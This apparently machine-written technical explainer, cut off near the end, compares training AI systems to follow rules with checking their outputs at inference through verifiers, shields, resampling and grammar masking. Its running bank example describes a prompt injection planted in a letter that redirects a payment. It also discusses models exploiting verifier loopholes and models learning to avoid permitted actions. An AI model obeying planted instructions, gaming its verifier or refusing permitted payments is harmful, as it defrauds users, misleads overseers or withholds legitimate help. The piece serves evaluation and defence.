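# Training for compliance or checking outputs at inference: what each achieves, and what remains when the check is removed

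## Two ways to make a system comply, and how to compare them

AI systems often need to follow rules. A customer-service chatbot must not give out private data, and a robot must not drive into people. Developers have two broad ways to achieve this. They can train the system, adjusting its model's parameters until it tends to produce outputs that follow the rule. Or they can leave the model unchanged and check its outputs at inference, when the finished model is in use, before those outputs take effect. Many systems combine the two, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes and how much of the good behaviour would remain if the check were switched off.

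Suppose a bank's assistant is a language model that reads customers' messages and can call tools, which are small programs that look up a balance, open a file or send money. The bank's one rule is that the assistant may pay only recipients whom the account holder has named. This rule comes from *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026), a single-author preprint that trains tool-using agents on the results of checking their actions against such rules. A customer writes, "Please pay my landlord, Anna Weber, the amount in the attached letter," but a fraudster has planted a line in the letter telling the assistant to send the money to a different account. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives the customer's request and the letter as one stream of text. If the assistant follows the planted line, it breaks the rule and the money is lost.

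### Rules, verifiers and filters

An output or action complies when it satisfies a stated rule. Compliance is separate from usefulness, since an assistant that never pays anyone complies perfectly with the bank's rule but is useless to customers. A rule can also block a payment the customer wants. If the customer's message reads "pay the attached bill" and the payee's account number appears only on the bill, a strict reading of the rule forbids the payment.

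A verifier is a program or model that judges whether an output or action complies. The bank could use a short program that compares the recipient of each proposed transfer with the names in the customer's messages. The program must track where text came from, or the fraudster could satisfy the rule by writing a name into the letter. Yu's verifier never counts text returned by a tool as something the user said. Other rules need more than string matching. *CAPE* (Ball, 2025) distinguishes between properties that code can check from the structure of an output, such as whether every factual claim carries a citation, and properties that depend on meaning, such as whether a step of an argument is valid. For the second kind, Ball trains a model to apply an explicit rubric, but that model also makes mistakes.

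The verifier only gives a verdict, and the filter acts on that verdict at inference. Control engineers make a similar division. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) splits a safety filter into a monitor that decides whether a proposed action preserves safety, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and an intervention scheme that overrides any action the monitor flags. The monitor corresponds to the verifier, and the fallback policy and intervention scheme correspond to the filter. The distinction is useful because one verifier can be used with several different filters and can also supply training data.

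A filter can block, resample, correct or mask an output. Blocking is the simplest. If the filter blocks the transfer, the assistant has to try something else or give up. A gate is a filter that allows or refuses each tool call of an agent (a model that acts through tools over several steps), and a gate on the money-sending tool is the obvious safeguard for the bank. A resampling filter discards the bad output and has the model generate another, until one passes or the limit on attempts is reached.

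A correcting filter changes the output into one that complies. In robotics this usually means the nearest safe action. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, write it as a projection:

u_safe = the action u in C(x) that minimises ‖u − u_proposed‖²

Here x is the current state and C(x) is the set of actions that are safe in that state. If the proposed action is already in the set, the filter leaves it unchanged. Correction suits quantities such as a steering angle, because an angle that is slightly too sharp can be replaced with the nearest safe one. Blocking makes more sense for the bank's rule, because there is no nearest right payee to substitute for a wrong one.

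A mask removes forbidden options before the model chooses. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes its use in game-playing programs, so that they sample only from valid moves. The bank could do the same by restricting the recipient field to names from the customer's messages. Suppose the model gives the fraudster's account a probability of 0.5, Anna Weber 0.3 and the electricity company 0.2. The mask sets the fraudster's probability to zero and rescales the rest, which gives Anna Weber 0.6 and the electricity company 0.4. The model itself is unchanged and still gives the fraudster's account 0.5 before masking, but someone who sees only the masked choices would not know this.

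Masking and correcting differ mainly in when the filter acts. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) call both "shields" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. A masking shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before each decision, while a correcting shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it only if it would violate the specification. They want either kind to restrict the agent as little as possible, forbidding only actions that could endanger safe behaviour.

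### Training on the verifier's verdicts

Developers can also use the same verdicts to change the model. They start from the base model, which is the model before any training for compliance. In robotics and games, the base model is a policy (a learned mapping from situations to actions) trained on the task alone. Developers use a verifier for training in three main ways.

Fine-tuning on accepted outputs is the simplest training method. The developer has the model attempt each training task several times, runs the verifier over the attempts, and trains the model to reproduce the accepted ones. Training minimises −Σ log p(y|x) over the accepted outputs y for tasks x, which makes those outputs more probable. *Self-Explore* (2024) describes a version called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which a model learns from its own correct generations. *V-STaR* (2024) contrasts that single pass with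 an older method, STaR, which repeats the cycle with each newly trained model. The bank would have to select for task success as well as compliance, or the training set would fill with transcripts in which the assistant did nothing. Ball's variant repairs a rejected output, checks it again, and trains on the repaired version, so that failures also yield examples of what to do. Without this repair step, the model trains only on good examples, and nothing in its training marks the payment to the fraudster as wrong.

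Preference training uses the rejected outputs too. The developer pairs an accepted output with a rejected one for the same task and trains the model to favour the accepted one. The most common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which, as *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains, works on the pairs directly and needs no separate reward model. Write g(y) for the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an output y, compared with a frozen reference copy of the model. DPO then maximises

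log σ( β · ( g(accepted) − g(rejected) ) )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that scales the comparison. Only the difference between the two terms matters, so the model can improve its score just by making the rejected output less likely.

The choice of pairs therefore matters. A transcript in which the assistant opened the letter, read the amount correctly and then paid the fraudster contains one bad step among several good ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026) therefore recommends pairing single steps that start from the same state, one passing and one failing, so that training does not penalize the whole sequence. Yu cuts off each rejected transcript right after the assistant turn that contains the forbidden call. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) branches several continuations from one point and keeps a pair only when one continuation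 fully succeeds and the other fails. Even then, if nearly every rejected example contains a payment and few accepted ones do, the model may learn to stop paying anyone. This is avoidance, in which violations fall because the model stops using an action altogether, even where the rule permits it.

Reinforcement learning uses the verdict as a reward. The model acts, the verifier scores the result, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Yu gives a simple form for this reward, r = u − λv, where u is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 otherwise, v is the number of forbidden calls, and λ is the penalty for each. If λ is too small, the reward can favour breaking a rule over doing nothing. With λ = 0.5, an assistant that pays the landlord but also makes one forbidden transfer scores 0.5, while one that does nothing scores 0. With λ = 2, the first assistant's score falls to −1.

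A verifier's errors become part of what training rewards. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* that outside mathematics and code, the verifier only approximates the real objective and nobody measures how closely, so a rising reward may only mean that the model has found a loophole. If the bank's program searched the customer's messages for the recipient's name and accepted any match, it would approve a payment to a company the customer had mentioned only to write "never pay them again".

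A filter can also run during training, as is common in robotics. The developer then cannot assume that the model has learned the rule, because the filter was there to catch every mistake. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, warn that a policy trained this way "may never internalize the constraint", and *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) notes that an agent may come to depend on the filter and perform poorly without it. Internalisation means that the trained model complies without a filter at inference. A filter-off test checks for this by evaluating the model's outputs with every inference-time filter removed.

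### The four-cell comparison

A filter-off test of the trained model needs something to compare with. The four-cell comparison measures the base model and the trained model, each with the filter on and off, on the same tasks. Here are invented violation rates for the banking assistant:

| | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 0% |
| Trained model | 10% | 0% |

The top row shows the filter's effect on an untrained model, a drop from 40% to zero. The left-hand column shows the effect of training, a drop from 40% to 10%. A developer who published only the bottom right-hand cell would have a perfect score but could not tell whether it came from training or the filter. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) points out that a verifier or selector added at inference becomes part of what a score measures. *DeFAb* (2026) recommends a similar separation when a verifier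 both selects training data and gives the model feedback on its attempts, since a gain from one use does not show that the other helps.

Violations in this table are payments that went through. A blocked attempt does no harm while the gate is on, but what the assistant tried to do still matters. The intervention rate measures this as the share of outputs or trajectories in which the filter has to act, where a trajectory is the full run of messages and tool calls in one task. In the invented case, we would expect a rate of about 40% for the base model and 10% for the trained one. The rates may not match these figures exactly, because a blocked attempt can change what the assistant does next.

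The retained share puts the effect of removing the filter into one number. It is the part of the total reduction in violations that remains when the filter is switched off:

Retained share = (V_base,off − V_trained,off) / (V_base,off − V_trained,on)

V is the violation rate in the cell that its subscript indicates. For the banking assistant, this gives (40 − 10) / (40 − 0) = 30/40, so the system retains 75% of the reduction, and the other 25% depends on the filter.

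The retained share can be negative. If a model trained behind a filter made forbidden payments in 50% of tasks once the filter was removed, the share would be (40 − 50) / 40, or −25%, because the trained model would be worse than the base model. The share also doesn't reflect how high the rates are. Rates of 4%, 1% and 0% give the same 75% as rates of 40%, 10% and 0%, although the difference would matter a great deal to the bank. When the base rate is as low as 4%, a few test cases can also change the share substantially. The formula leaves out the base model's rate with the filter on. In the invented table that rate is zero, so the filter would have stopped every forbidden payment without any training, but the retained share of 75% doesn't show this.

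Retention also doesn't measure usefulness, since an assistant that has learned to refuse every transfer would retain 100%. Any table of violation rates therefore needs a second table showing the share of tasks completed, preferably with a separate count for tasks that require a payment.

Finally, the share depends on the verifier that counts the violations. If the gate and the evaluation use the same program, and the gate blocks every call the program rejects, the filter-on cells are zero by construction. A payment that the program wrongly approves goes through uncounted. If the same program also supplied the training signal, the model may have learned to make exactly those payments. A second verifier, or people reading a sample of transcripts, can catch some of them.

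### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The filter works" can mean that the filter is enough for safety, a claim tested by the cell for the base model with the filter on. The claim holds if the verifier catches every violation that matters, no action can bypass the filter, and the filter steps in early enough. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge, so a verifier that checked only the present moment would detect the danger too late. The bank's gate can stop a transfer at the last instant, but it protects only against breaches of the rule it encodes, so an assistant could pay the right landlord ten times and still comply with the rule about named recipients.

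Even if a filter is enough to make a system comply, its drawbacks may not be acceptable. Yu writes that a runtime gate permanently adds latency, and that it also makes the system less useful where the policy is stricter than the task requires. Resampling multiplies the computation. The best-of-8 baseline in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) takes eight generations and eight verifier passes per prompt, while a trained model produces one answer. Cao and Borrelli note that frequent or large corrections can push a robot's motion far from what the designer intended. Training also costs money and can damage abilities unrelated to the rule, so neither method has fewer drawbacks by default.

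Training can also reduce how often a filter intervenes without making the filter unnecessary. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robot policies to cooperate with a filter that stays in place, so that they avoid needless overrides. A low intervention rate in such a system benefits its operator, but it does not measure how the robot would behave without the filter.

Only a test with the filter off can support the further claim that the model has learned the rule. A low violation rate in that test is not enough, because a model that avoids the payment tool would also have one. The bank would want pairs of tasks that are identical except for whether the customer named the recipient or only the letter did. An assistant that has learned the rule pays when the customer named the recipient and declines when only the letter did, while one that has learned to avoid the payment tool declines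 both times. The tasks should also be new to the model, since it might otherwise have memorised particular payees.

A model can pass all of this and still have no guarantee of compliance. Cao and Borrelli observe that when a filter enforces safety on a policy's actions, the guarantee does not extend to the policy without the filter. A bank that can keep checking its assistant's outputs at little cost has no reason to stop just because the assistant has learned the rule. Learning the rule matters more when the check cannot run alongside the model, for instance when a developer publishes a model's parameters and other people run it on their own machines, or when a walking robot has too little onboard computing power to solve a correction problem at every step.

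## An untrained model with a verifier: what checking and resampling can deliver

The invented table for the banking assistant showed no violations with the filter on because it assumed a verifier that never approves a bad payment. Real verifiers approve some bad outputs and reject some good ones, and how much those errors matter depends on how often the model complies without the check.

### How far resampling lowers the violation rate

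Suppose the filter draws outputs one at a time and releases the first one that the verifier accepts. On each draw the model complies with probability p. The verifier accepts a compliant output with probability s and a violation with probability f. An output can therefore pass in two ways, by complying and being recognised as compliant, or by violating the rule and slipping through. The share of draws that the verifier accepts is

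q = ps + (1 − p)f

The number of draws up to the first acceptance follows a geometric distribution, so it averages 1/q. Among the accepted outputs, the share of violations is

(1 − p)f / q

These formulas apply to one prompt at a time and assume independence across draws. Each draw must comply with the same probability p, regardless of earlier draws, and the verifier must have the same error rates on every draw. The average of 1/q also assumes no limit on the number of draws.

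Take a verifier with s = 0.95 and f = 0.05, and two models, one that usually complies and one that rarely does:

| | p = 0.6 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations without the filter | 40% | 95% |
| Violations among accepted outputs | 3.4% | 50% |
| Average number of samples | 1.7 | 10.5 |
| Prompts with no accepted answer after 10 tries | under 0.1% | 37% |

The verifier is equally accurate in both columns. The difference is easier to see in odds. Dividing the violations among accepted outputs by the compliant ones gives

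(1 − p)/p × f/s

so the filter multiplies the odds of a violation by f/s, which is 1/19 here. At p = 0.6 the odds fall from 2 to 3 to 2 to 57. At p = 0.05 they start at 19 to 1 and end at 1 to 1. To bring the second model down to 3.4% as well, the verifier would have to wrongly accept only about 0.18% of violations instead of 5%.

The number of tries appears nowhere in that expression. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a single-author preprint, derives the chance that the filter releases a correct output within N tries, which in the notation used here is

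(ps/q) × (1 − (1 − q)^N)

Only the second factor depends on N, and it is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of the N tries. At p = 0.05, going from 10 tries to 100 raises both the share of prompts with a compliant answer and the share with a violating answer from 32% to 50%.

If p = 0, the first factor is zero and no amount of resampling solves the prompt. The example verifier would still accept a violation after about 20 draws on average, while a verifier with f = 0 would reject every draw.

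### Prompts differ, and verifiers repeat their mistakes

Very different prompts can produce the same average violation rate. Suppose 40% of the bank assistant's payments break the rule. Every letter might cause a violation 40% of the time, in which case the formulas apply with p = 0.6. Or 40% of the letters might contain a planted instruction that always causes a violation, while the rest never cause one. In both cases, 3.4% of the outputs accepted after one try are violations. With resampling, that share stays at 3.4% in the first case. In the second, the harmless letters soon produce an accepted output, but the filter keeps resampling on the others until the verifier wrongly accepts a violation. The share rises to 21% with up to ten tries and to 40% with no limit.

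Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had language models write short programs for HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They used the original unit tests as the verifier, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to see which accepted programs were correct. One problem asked for only the positive numbers in a list. A wrong solution that converted decimals to whole numbers passed the original tests because those contained only whole numbers. Such false acceptances became more common with more attempts, since the models solved the easy problems within a few tries and only the hard ones remained.

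They then scored the results with a penalty for mistakes. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed the tests lost a fixed number of points, and finding no passing program scored zero. With a penalty of 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even when computation was treated as free. With a large enough penalty, the best number was zero. The formulas above give the same trade-off. If a violation does c times as much harm as a compliant output does good, releasing accepted outputs is worthwhile only when ps is greater than c(1 − p)f. With the example verifier, c can be as high as 28 at p = 0.6, but at p = 0.05 any c above 1 makes using the system worse than releasing nothing. The limit of five attempts is specific to these 2024 models and this penalty, and some model families gained from many more attempts when the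 penalty was lower, but the ceiling on accuracy applies to any verifier with f above zero.

When problems vary in difficulty, the average success rate also overstates how much resampling helps. In the data that Iyengar analysed, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, solved problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

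A developer might try to lower f by asking several verifiers and following the majority. This helps only if the verifiers make different mistakes. Iyengar tested this with eight language models judging answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. One randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones, making it a far weaker verifier than the one in the example. A majority of nine such calls accepted slightly more of both, 95.5% and 53.4%. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so adding votes did not help reject them. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less. Nine calls cut wrong acceptances by a quarter and raised the share of questions answered correctly by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the number of samples.

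f also depends on which model the verifier is checking. Iyengar reports that wrong programs by GPT-4o passed HumanEval's original tests 31% of the time, against 1.5% for the much weaker Vicuna-7B. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed the tests were more often wrong when a weaker model had written them. These findings can both be true, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes but the ones it makes are harder to catch. With s = 0.95, a model with p = 0.9 and f = 0.3 has 3.4% violations among its accepted outputs, and one with p = 0.1 and f = 0.05 has 32%. A bank that moves its assistant to a new model therefore has to measure f again.

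Wrongly rejecting good outputs matters most when the model cannot try again. Iyengar looked at software agents fixing reported bugs in SWE-Bench Verified, where a language model judged each proposed fix. When the agent had only one attempt, filtering out fixes that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of bugs resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

### Picking the highest score instead of the first pass

The verifier is often a reward model, which gives each output a score instead of a yes or no. Best-of-N sampling draws N outputs and returns the one with the highest score. Drawing more samples can make the result worse, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad output that the reward model scores too highly.

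Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how large this effect can be. They measure how far the average quality of best-of-N falls short of a better policy chosen for comparison. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constant factors, the shortfall is at most

C · log(1/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

Here ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's outputs. C measures how rarely the base model produces the outputs that the better policy would give. If exactly one output is good and the base model produces it with probability p, then C = 1/p, which is 20 at p = 0.05 and infinite at p = 0.

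Quadrupling N cuts the first term to a quarter, because a good output is more likely to turn up, but doubles the second term, which comes from the reward model's errors. The best value of N balances the two terms, and a developer may not know what it is. Huang and colleagues also prove that the shortfall does grow with √N in some cases, so the second term isn't just the result of a loose calculation. Those are worst cases built for the proof, but in an experiment on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy under best-of-N also rose and then fell as N increased.

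They propose a different selection method, InferenceTimePessimism, which penalises straying too far from the base model's output distribution. Its guaranteed minimum quality does not fall as N grows, but the developer has to tune the strength of the penalty. It cannot make up for a base model that almost never produces a good output. For any method that only samples from the base model and scores the results, there are cases in which the shortfall is at least ¼ · √(C · ε²), which increases with C.

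Whether scores or verdicts work better depends on the task. In Iyengar's comparison, returning the answer with the highest combined score from many verifiers got 86–93% of MATH-500 right, against about 81% when judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, the same scoring method was right about 43% of the time, less often than a single call to a judge. Iyengar's method, SPLIT, fits the formulas to a small labelled sample of tasks, then chooses the models, the number of samples and the amount of checking. Across the settings tested, it came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting.

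### Checking the reasoning before it is finished

Resampling and best-of-N draw more outputs from the model without changing it. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier to correct the model partway through a single attempt. The preprint first appeared in February 2026, and the figures here come from a later revision.

The developer starts with a policy in ordinary language, and a strong language model (Claude Opus 4.7 in the experiments) turns each rule into a short program, called a verifier, and records when it should run. One rule for an online shop requires refunds for cancelled orders to go to the original source of payment. Its verifier runs whenever the agent is about to cancel an order and compares the refund's destination with that source. The language model can also write the rule as a formal specification in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and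 prove that the program matches it. A person then only has to check that the specification matches the policy.

With agents, the verifiers run on tool calls and their results. Puzzles have no such checkpoints, so the system checks the reasoning after every 40 paragraph breaks. A separate copy of the model reads the text so far and extracts the facts the verifier needs, such as the moves made through a maze. The main run continues during the check, so checking adds almost no time when nothing is wrong. Only tool calls that would change something, such as a customer's record, have to wait for the verifier's result. If some facts are still missing, the verifier can return "unknown", and the run continues.

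When a verifier finds a violation, the system discards everything the model has written since the check began. It adds the verifier's message to the reasoning and lets the model continue from there. After five corrections, the system stops and returns no solution.

Feedback of this kind changes p, which resampling treats as fixed. Bhat and colleagues measured the change by replaying saved maze runs with and without the verifier's message and comparing the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. The first message raised this probability from 0.40 to 0.88 on average. In SpatialMap, a set of puzzles about where objects lie on a map, the average gain per message was only 7.9 points.

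They also describe a long run as a chain of steps. At each step, a compliant run breaks a rule with probability δ, and a run in breach recovers without help with probability γ, so over many steps it complies γ/(γ + δ) of the time. For two rules in a customer-service test, they estimated δ = 0.45 and γ = 0 without checking, so a long enough run would eventually break a rule and never recover. Under this description, feedback is sure to help if it repairs real violations at least as often as the model would by itself, and if false alarms either never happen or do no extra damage. With interwhen switched on, compliance with those two rules rose from 62% to 100%.

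The customer-service test was the telecom part of τ²-bench, which has 114 tasks. The model was Qwen3-30B, an open model, with no extra training. The score combines whether the task ended in the right state with whether the agent took the right actions:

| Source of the verifiers | Score | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| No verifiers | 32.2% | 100% |
| Written policy | 42.1% | 117% |
| Policy and trial runs | 71.1% | 97% |
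| Policy, trial runs and the customer's request | 87.7% | 97% |

The written policy accounts for only ten points of the gain. Bhat and colleagues then ran the model on ten training tasks and found rules that the benchmark enforced but that were missing from the policy or misstated in it. For example, the policy allowed an agent to add at most 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, while the benchmark expected exactly 2 GB. For the last row, a small model read each request and listed the tool calls needed to complete it. This checks whether the agent finished the job, so part of the full 55-point gain is in usefulness rather than compliance.

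On puzzles, interwhen competed with other ways of spending computation at inference. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-30B, with the tokens used relative to a single unchecked run in brackets:

| | Maze | Lean programs (VERINA) | Large logic puzzles (ZebraLogic XL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unchecked run | 88.5% (100%) | 56.1% (100%) | 79.2% (100%) |
| Best of 4, with the model as its own critic | 88.6% (399%) | 56.6% (400%) | 96.8% (389%) |
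| interwhen, one run | 97.7% (133%) | 71.6% (134%) | 92.2% (103%) |
| interwhen, up to 4 runs | 97.9% (133%) | 76.5% (226%) | 99.5% (120%) |

This comparison favours interwhen, because interwhen used exact programs as verifiers while best-of-4 used a language model to judge answers. Bhat and colleagues therefore also ran the same programs on finished answers only, again with up to four attempts, and reached 88.8% on Maze, 64.0% on VERINA and 97.4% on the logic puzzles. An exact verifier at the end provided most of the improvement on the logic puzzles but almost none on Maze. The extra attempts on Maze used no additional tokens, which suggests that the final check hardly ever rejected an answer. A typical maze question asks for the number of right turns on a path, and a verifier can check the individual moves much more easily than a single number.

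Stricter checking also made agents less useful. On AgentSafetyBench, which tests whether agents avoid unsafe actions, the safety score rose from 48.8% to 72.3% with the full set of verifiers. Helpfulness on tasks that the agent could have completed safely fell from 98.2% to 89.3%, and the agents generated 32% more tokens. Bhat and colleagues attribute the drop in helpfulness to vague rules, such as one against calling tools before getting the necessary information, which led the verifiers to block too much.

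### The case for checking without training

A developer can change a verifier much faster than a model. When the 2 GB rule turned out to be wrong, Bhat and colleagues corrected the policy and regenerated the verifiers without changing the model's parameters. A model trained on the old rule would have needed new examples and more training, and might still have sometimes followed the old rule.

The same verifiers can serve several models, including those a company rents and cannot retrain. On the telecom tasks, they raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 47.1% to 84.3% and GPT-5.4 Mini's from 71.5% to 94.7%. A stronger model may have less to gain. On VitaBench, a harder test that involves booking travel, the larger GPT-5.4 rose from 55.0% to 57.7%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 17.0% to 23.0%.

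The other advantage is that a sound verifier, one with f = 0, guarantees that every output it accepts complies with the rule, however badly the model behaves. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of a proof checker, which never accepts an invalid proof. Training doesn't guarantee this, so Bhat and colleagues keep the check at inference.

As with the bank's gate, the guarantee covers only the rules that the developer has encoded, and Bhat and colleagues name missing rules as the main limitation of their system. The guarantee also depends on the verifier receiving the right facts. In their tests, the model that extracted these facts got 5 of about 12,000 maze states wrong and missed 15. There were no errors in 14,587 tool calls, where ordinary code could read the details directly.

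A sound verifier also doesn't guarantee an answer. With f = 0 and s = 0.95, a model that complies 5% of the time needs 21 samples on average, and 61% of prompts have no accepted answer after ten tries. The imperfect verifier leaves only 37% of prompts without one, but that is because it accepts many violations. If training raised p to 0.6, the average with the sound verifier would fall to 1.8 samples and nearly every prompt would get an answer within ten tries. The accepted outputs would all comply, as they did before training. With the imperfect verifier, the same training would also cut violations among accepted outputs from 50% to 3.4%, provided the trained model's remaining mistakes were no harder to catch.

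## Output formats: trained habit or enforced grammar

When the bank's assistant makes a payment, another program reads its output and accepts only one format. Most tools use JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields, and developers describe the fields they need in a JSON schema. A payment schema might require a recipient, written as text, and an amount, written as a number. Ordinary code can check whether a finished output matches the schema and whether an unfinished one still could. A filter can therefore block a mistake before the model writes it, without resampling.

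### How a schema becomes a mask

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software that runs the model draws one. Constrained decoding limits the draw to tokens that keep the output valid. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains the method with a schema for an object whose only field, "value", contains a number.

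The software first converts the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that generates exactly the valid outputs. Here the rules require an opening brace, the field name in quotation marks, a colon, a number and a closing brace. Because rules can refer to themselves, a grammar can also describe objects nested to any depth.

Before choosing each token, the software works out which tokens the grammar allows next. At the start, the grammar allows an opening brace. Once the model has written `{"val`, the grammar allows only tokens that continue the field name. The software masks every other token so that it can't be chosen, then samples from those that remain. It updates its position in the grammar and repeats the process until the object is complete.

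### OpenAI's figures from 2024

OpenAI combined training with masking when it launched Structured Outputs in August 2024. On OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, gpt-4-0613 scored less than 40%. The newer gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which OpenAI had trained to understand such schemas, scored 93% without masking and 100% with it.

If the older model counted as the base model, the retained share would be at least 88%. But the two models differ in much more than their training on schemas, so we can't attribute this figure to that training alone. We also have no result for the older model with the mask on. OpenAI did offer masking for that model's tool calls and promised that they would match the schema, which suggests that matching the schema did not depend on the new training.

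The promise did not hold when the model refused an unsafe request or when an output hit the length limit halfway through an object, and the feature supported only part of the JSON Schema language.

### Compliance with and without enforcement since 2025

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, collected almost 10,000 schemas, most of them from real software. They tested a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, by itself and with several masking engines. The table shows how often the output was valid, with Guidance, an open-source engine, as the example:

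| | Function calls | GitHub, easy | GitHub, medium | GitHub, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90% | 65% | 38% | 13% |
| With Guidance, all schemas | 96% | 86% | 69% | 41% |
| With Guidance, schemas it accepted | 98% | 96% | 87% | 69% |

Masking should produce valid output 100% of the time, but engines do not implement the whole schema language correctly, and some runs exceed the time limit. An engine can be too loose and let invalid outputs through, or too strict and block valid ones. Geng and colleagues also ran the official JSON Schema test suite. The XGrammar engine was too loose at least once in 38 of the 45 categories, and Guidance in only one. OpenAI's engine accepted just 9% of the hard GitHub schemas, but every output it produced for the schemas it accepted was valid.

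Larger and newer models need much less help with simple schemas. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models a schema in the prompt, with no mask. On 5,000 text tasks, the median model complied 97.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 99.97%. The company behind the benchmark also entered its own model, which did not finish first.

Models still make errors with stricter schemas. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026, also without a mask, and 28% of 3,997 attempts failed. Retries happen only after a failure, so including them makes this rate higher than the rate for first attempts. The most common fault was wrapping the JSON in formatting marks that a program could strip off, but only 48% of those outputs were valid after stripping. Other outputs were too long or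 broke a required pattern. For example, one schema required identifiers to begin with a lower-case letter, but a GPT-5.6 model wrote "888_7th_avenue" for an entity named after its street address.

Enforcement does not always work with complex schemas either. In tests for *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a dataset for extracting structured data, and excluding rate-limit failures, the Claude Sonnet 4.6 API rejected 4.5% of calls with the simplest schemas and 91% of calls with the most complex. In a small test on 115 meeting transcripts, Singh and colleagues found that turning on the provider's enforcement raised validity for two Gemini models but lowered it for GPT-5.4, from 86.9% to 80.8%. Schemas also cannot express some rules. Verma gives the example of checks across fields, such as whether a stated count matches the number of items listed, which still need a verifier after the output is finished.

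### How masking changes what the model writes

A valid payment can still have the wrong amount. In tests by Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.4's text outputs almost always matched the schema, but fewer than half were correct in every field. The scoring was strict, counting "USA" as wrong where the answer key had "United States", but many of the errors were real. Most such errors are unrelated to masking, but masking can add some because it allows any token that leaves a valid ending possible, however unlikely the model is to reach one.

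Suppose a model begins its output with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. A valid ending follows with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. Without a mask, the model produces these valid outputs:

- beginning with A: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009
- beginning with B: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

Opening A therefore accounts for 0.009 / 0.099, or 9%, of the valid outputs. Resampling until an output is valid would preserve that share but take about ten draws on average. Masking takes only one draw, but it produces A 90% of the time. Because both openings can lead to a valid output, the mask doesn't change the probability of either. After A, it forces the model to produce an ending that had a probability of only 1%.

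Geng and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a model is about to write 89,000. A JSON number cannot contain a comma, so the mask blocks the comma, and the model might write 890000 instead of 89000. In the bank's amount field, that would be a valid payment of ten times the right sum.

The distortion can occur even when the model doesn't prefer the bad opening. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) uses a grammar that accepts 00000 and the 16 five-digit binary strings beginning with 1. If the model gives all five-digit binary strings equal probability, 00000 should make up 1/17 of the valid outputs. With masking it makes up half, because the first digit is 0 half the time and the mask then allows only 0s.

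Park and colleagues introduced grammar-aligned decoding in 2024 to correct this. It multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing freely from that token, would produce a valid output, then rescales the results. In the example, the weights are 0.009 for A and 0.09 for B, which brings A back to 9%.

Calculating that chance exactly would mean adding up every possible continuation, so practical methods estimate it. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes one called ASAp, which starts with estimates that are too high and lowers them as its samples reveal invalid continuations. Suppose the ending in the example is a single token. The first draw is the same as ordinary masking, because ASAp initially treats both openings as certain to lead to a valid output. After a draw through A, ASAp removes the 99% of the probability there that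 belongs to invalid tokens, and A's share falls from 90% to about 8%. A draw through B then raises A's share to 9%.

Real outputs contain hundreds of tokens, so learning these chances takes many samples for the same prompt. *AdapTrack* (2025) reports that ASAp did about as well as plain masking on two sets of tasks. AdapTrack's own correction came closer to the model's distribution than either method on all four sets it reports. But all these corrections restore the model's preferences among valid outputs, and those preferences may be wrong.

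### Does enforcement make answers worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that strict formats could hurt performance on reasoning tasks while improving it on classification. That left open whether the harm came from asking for a format or from enforcing it.

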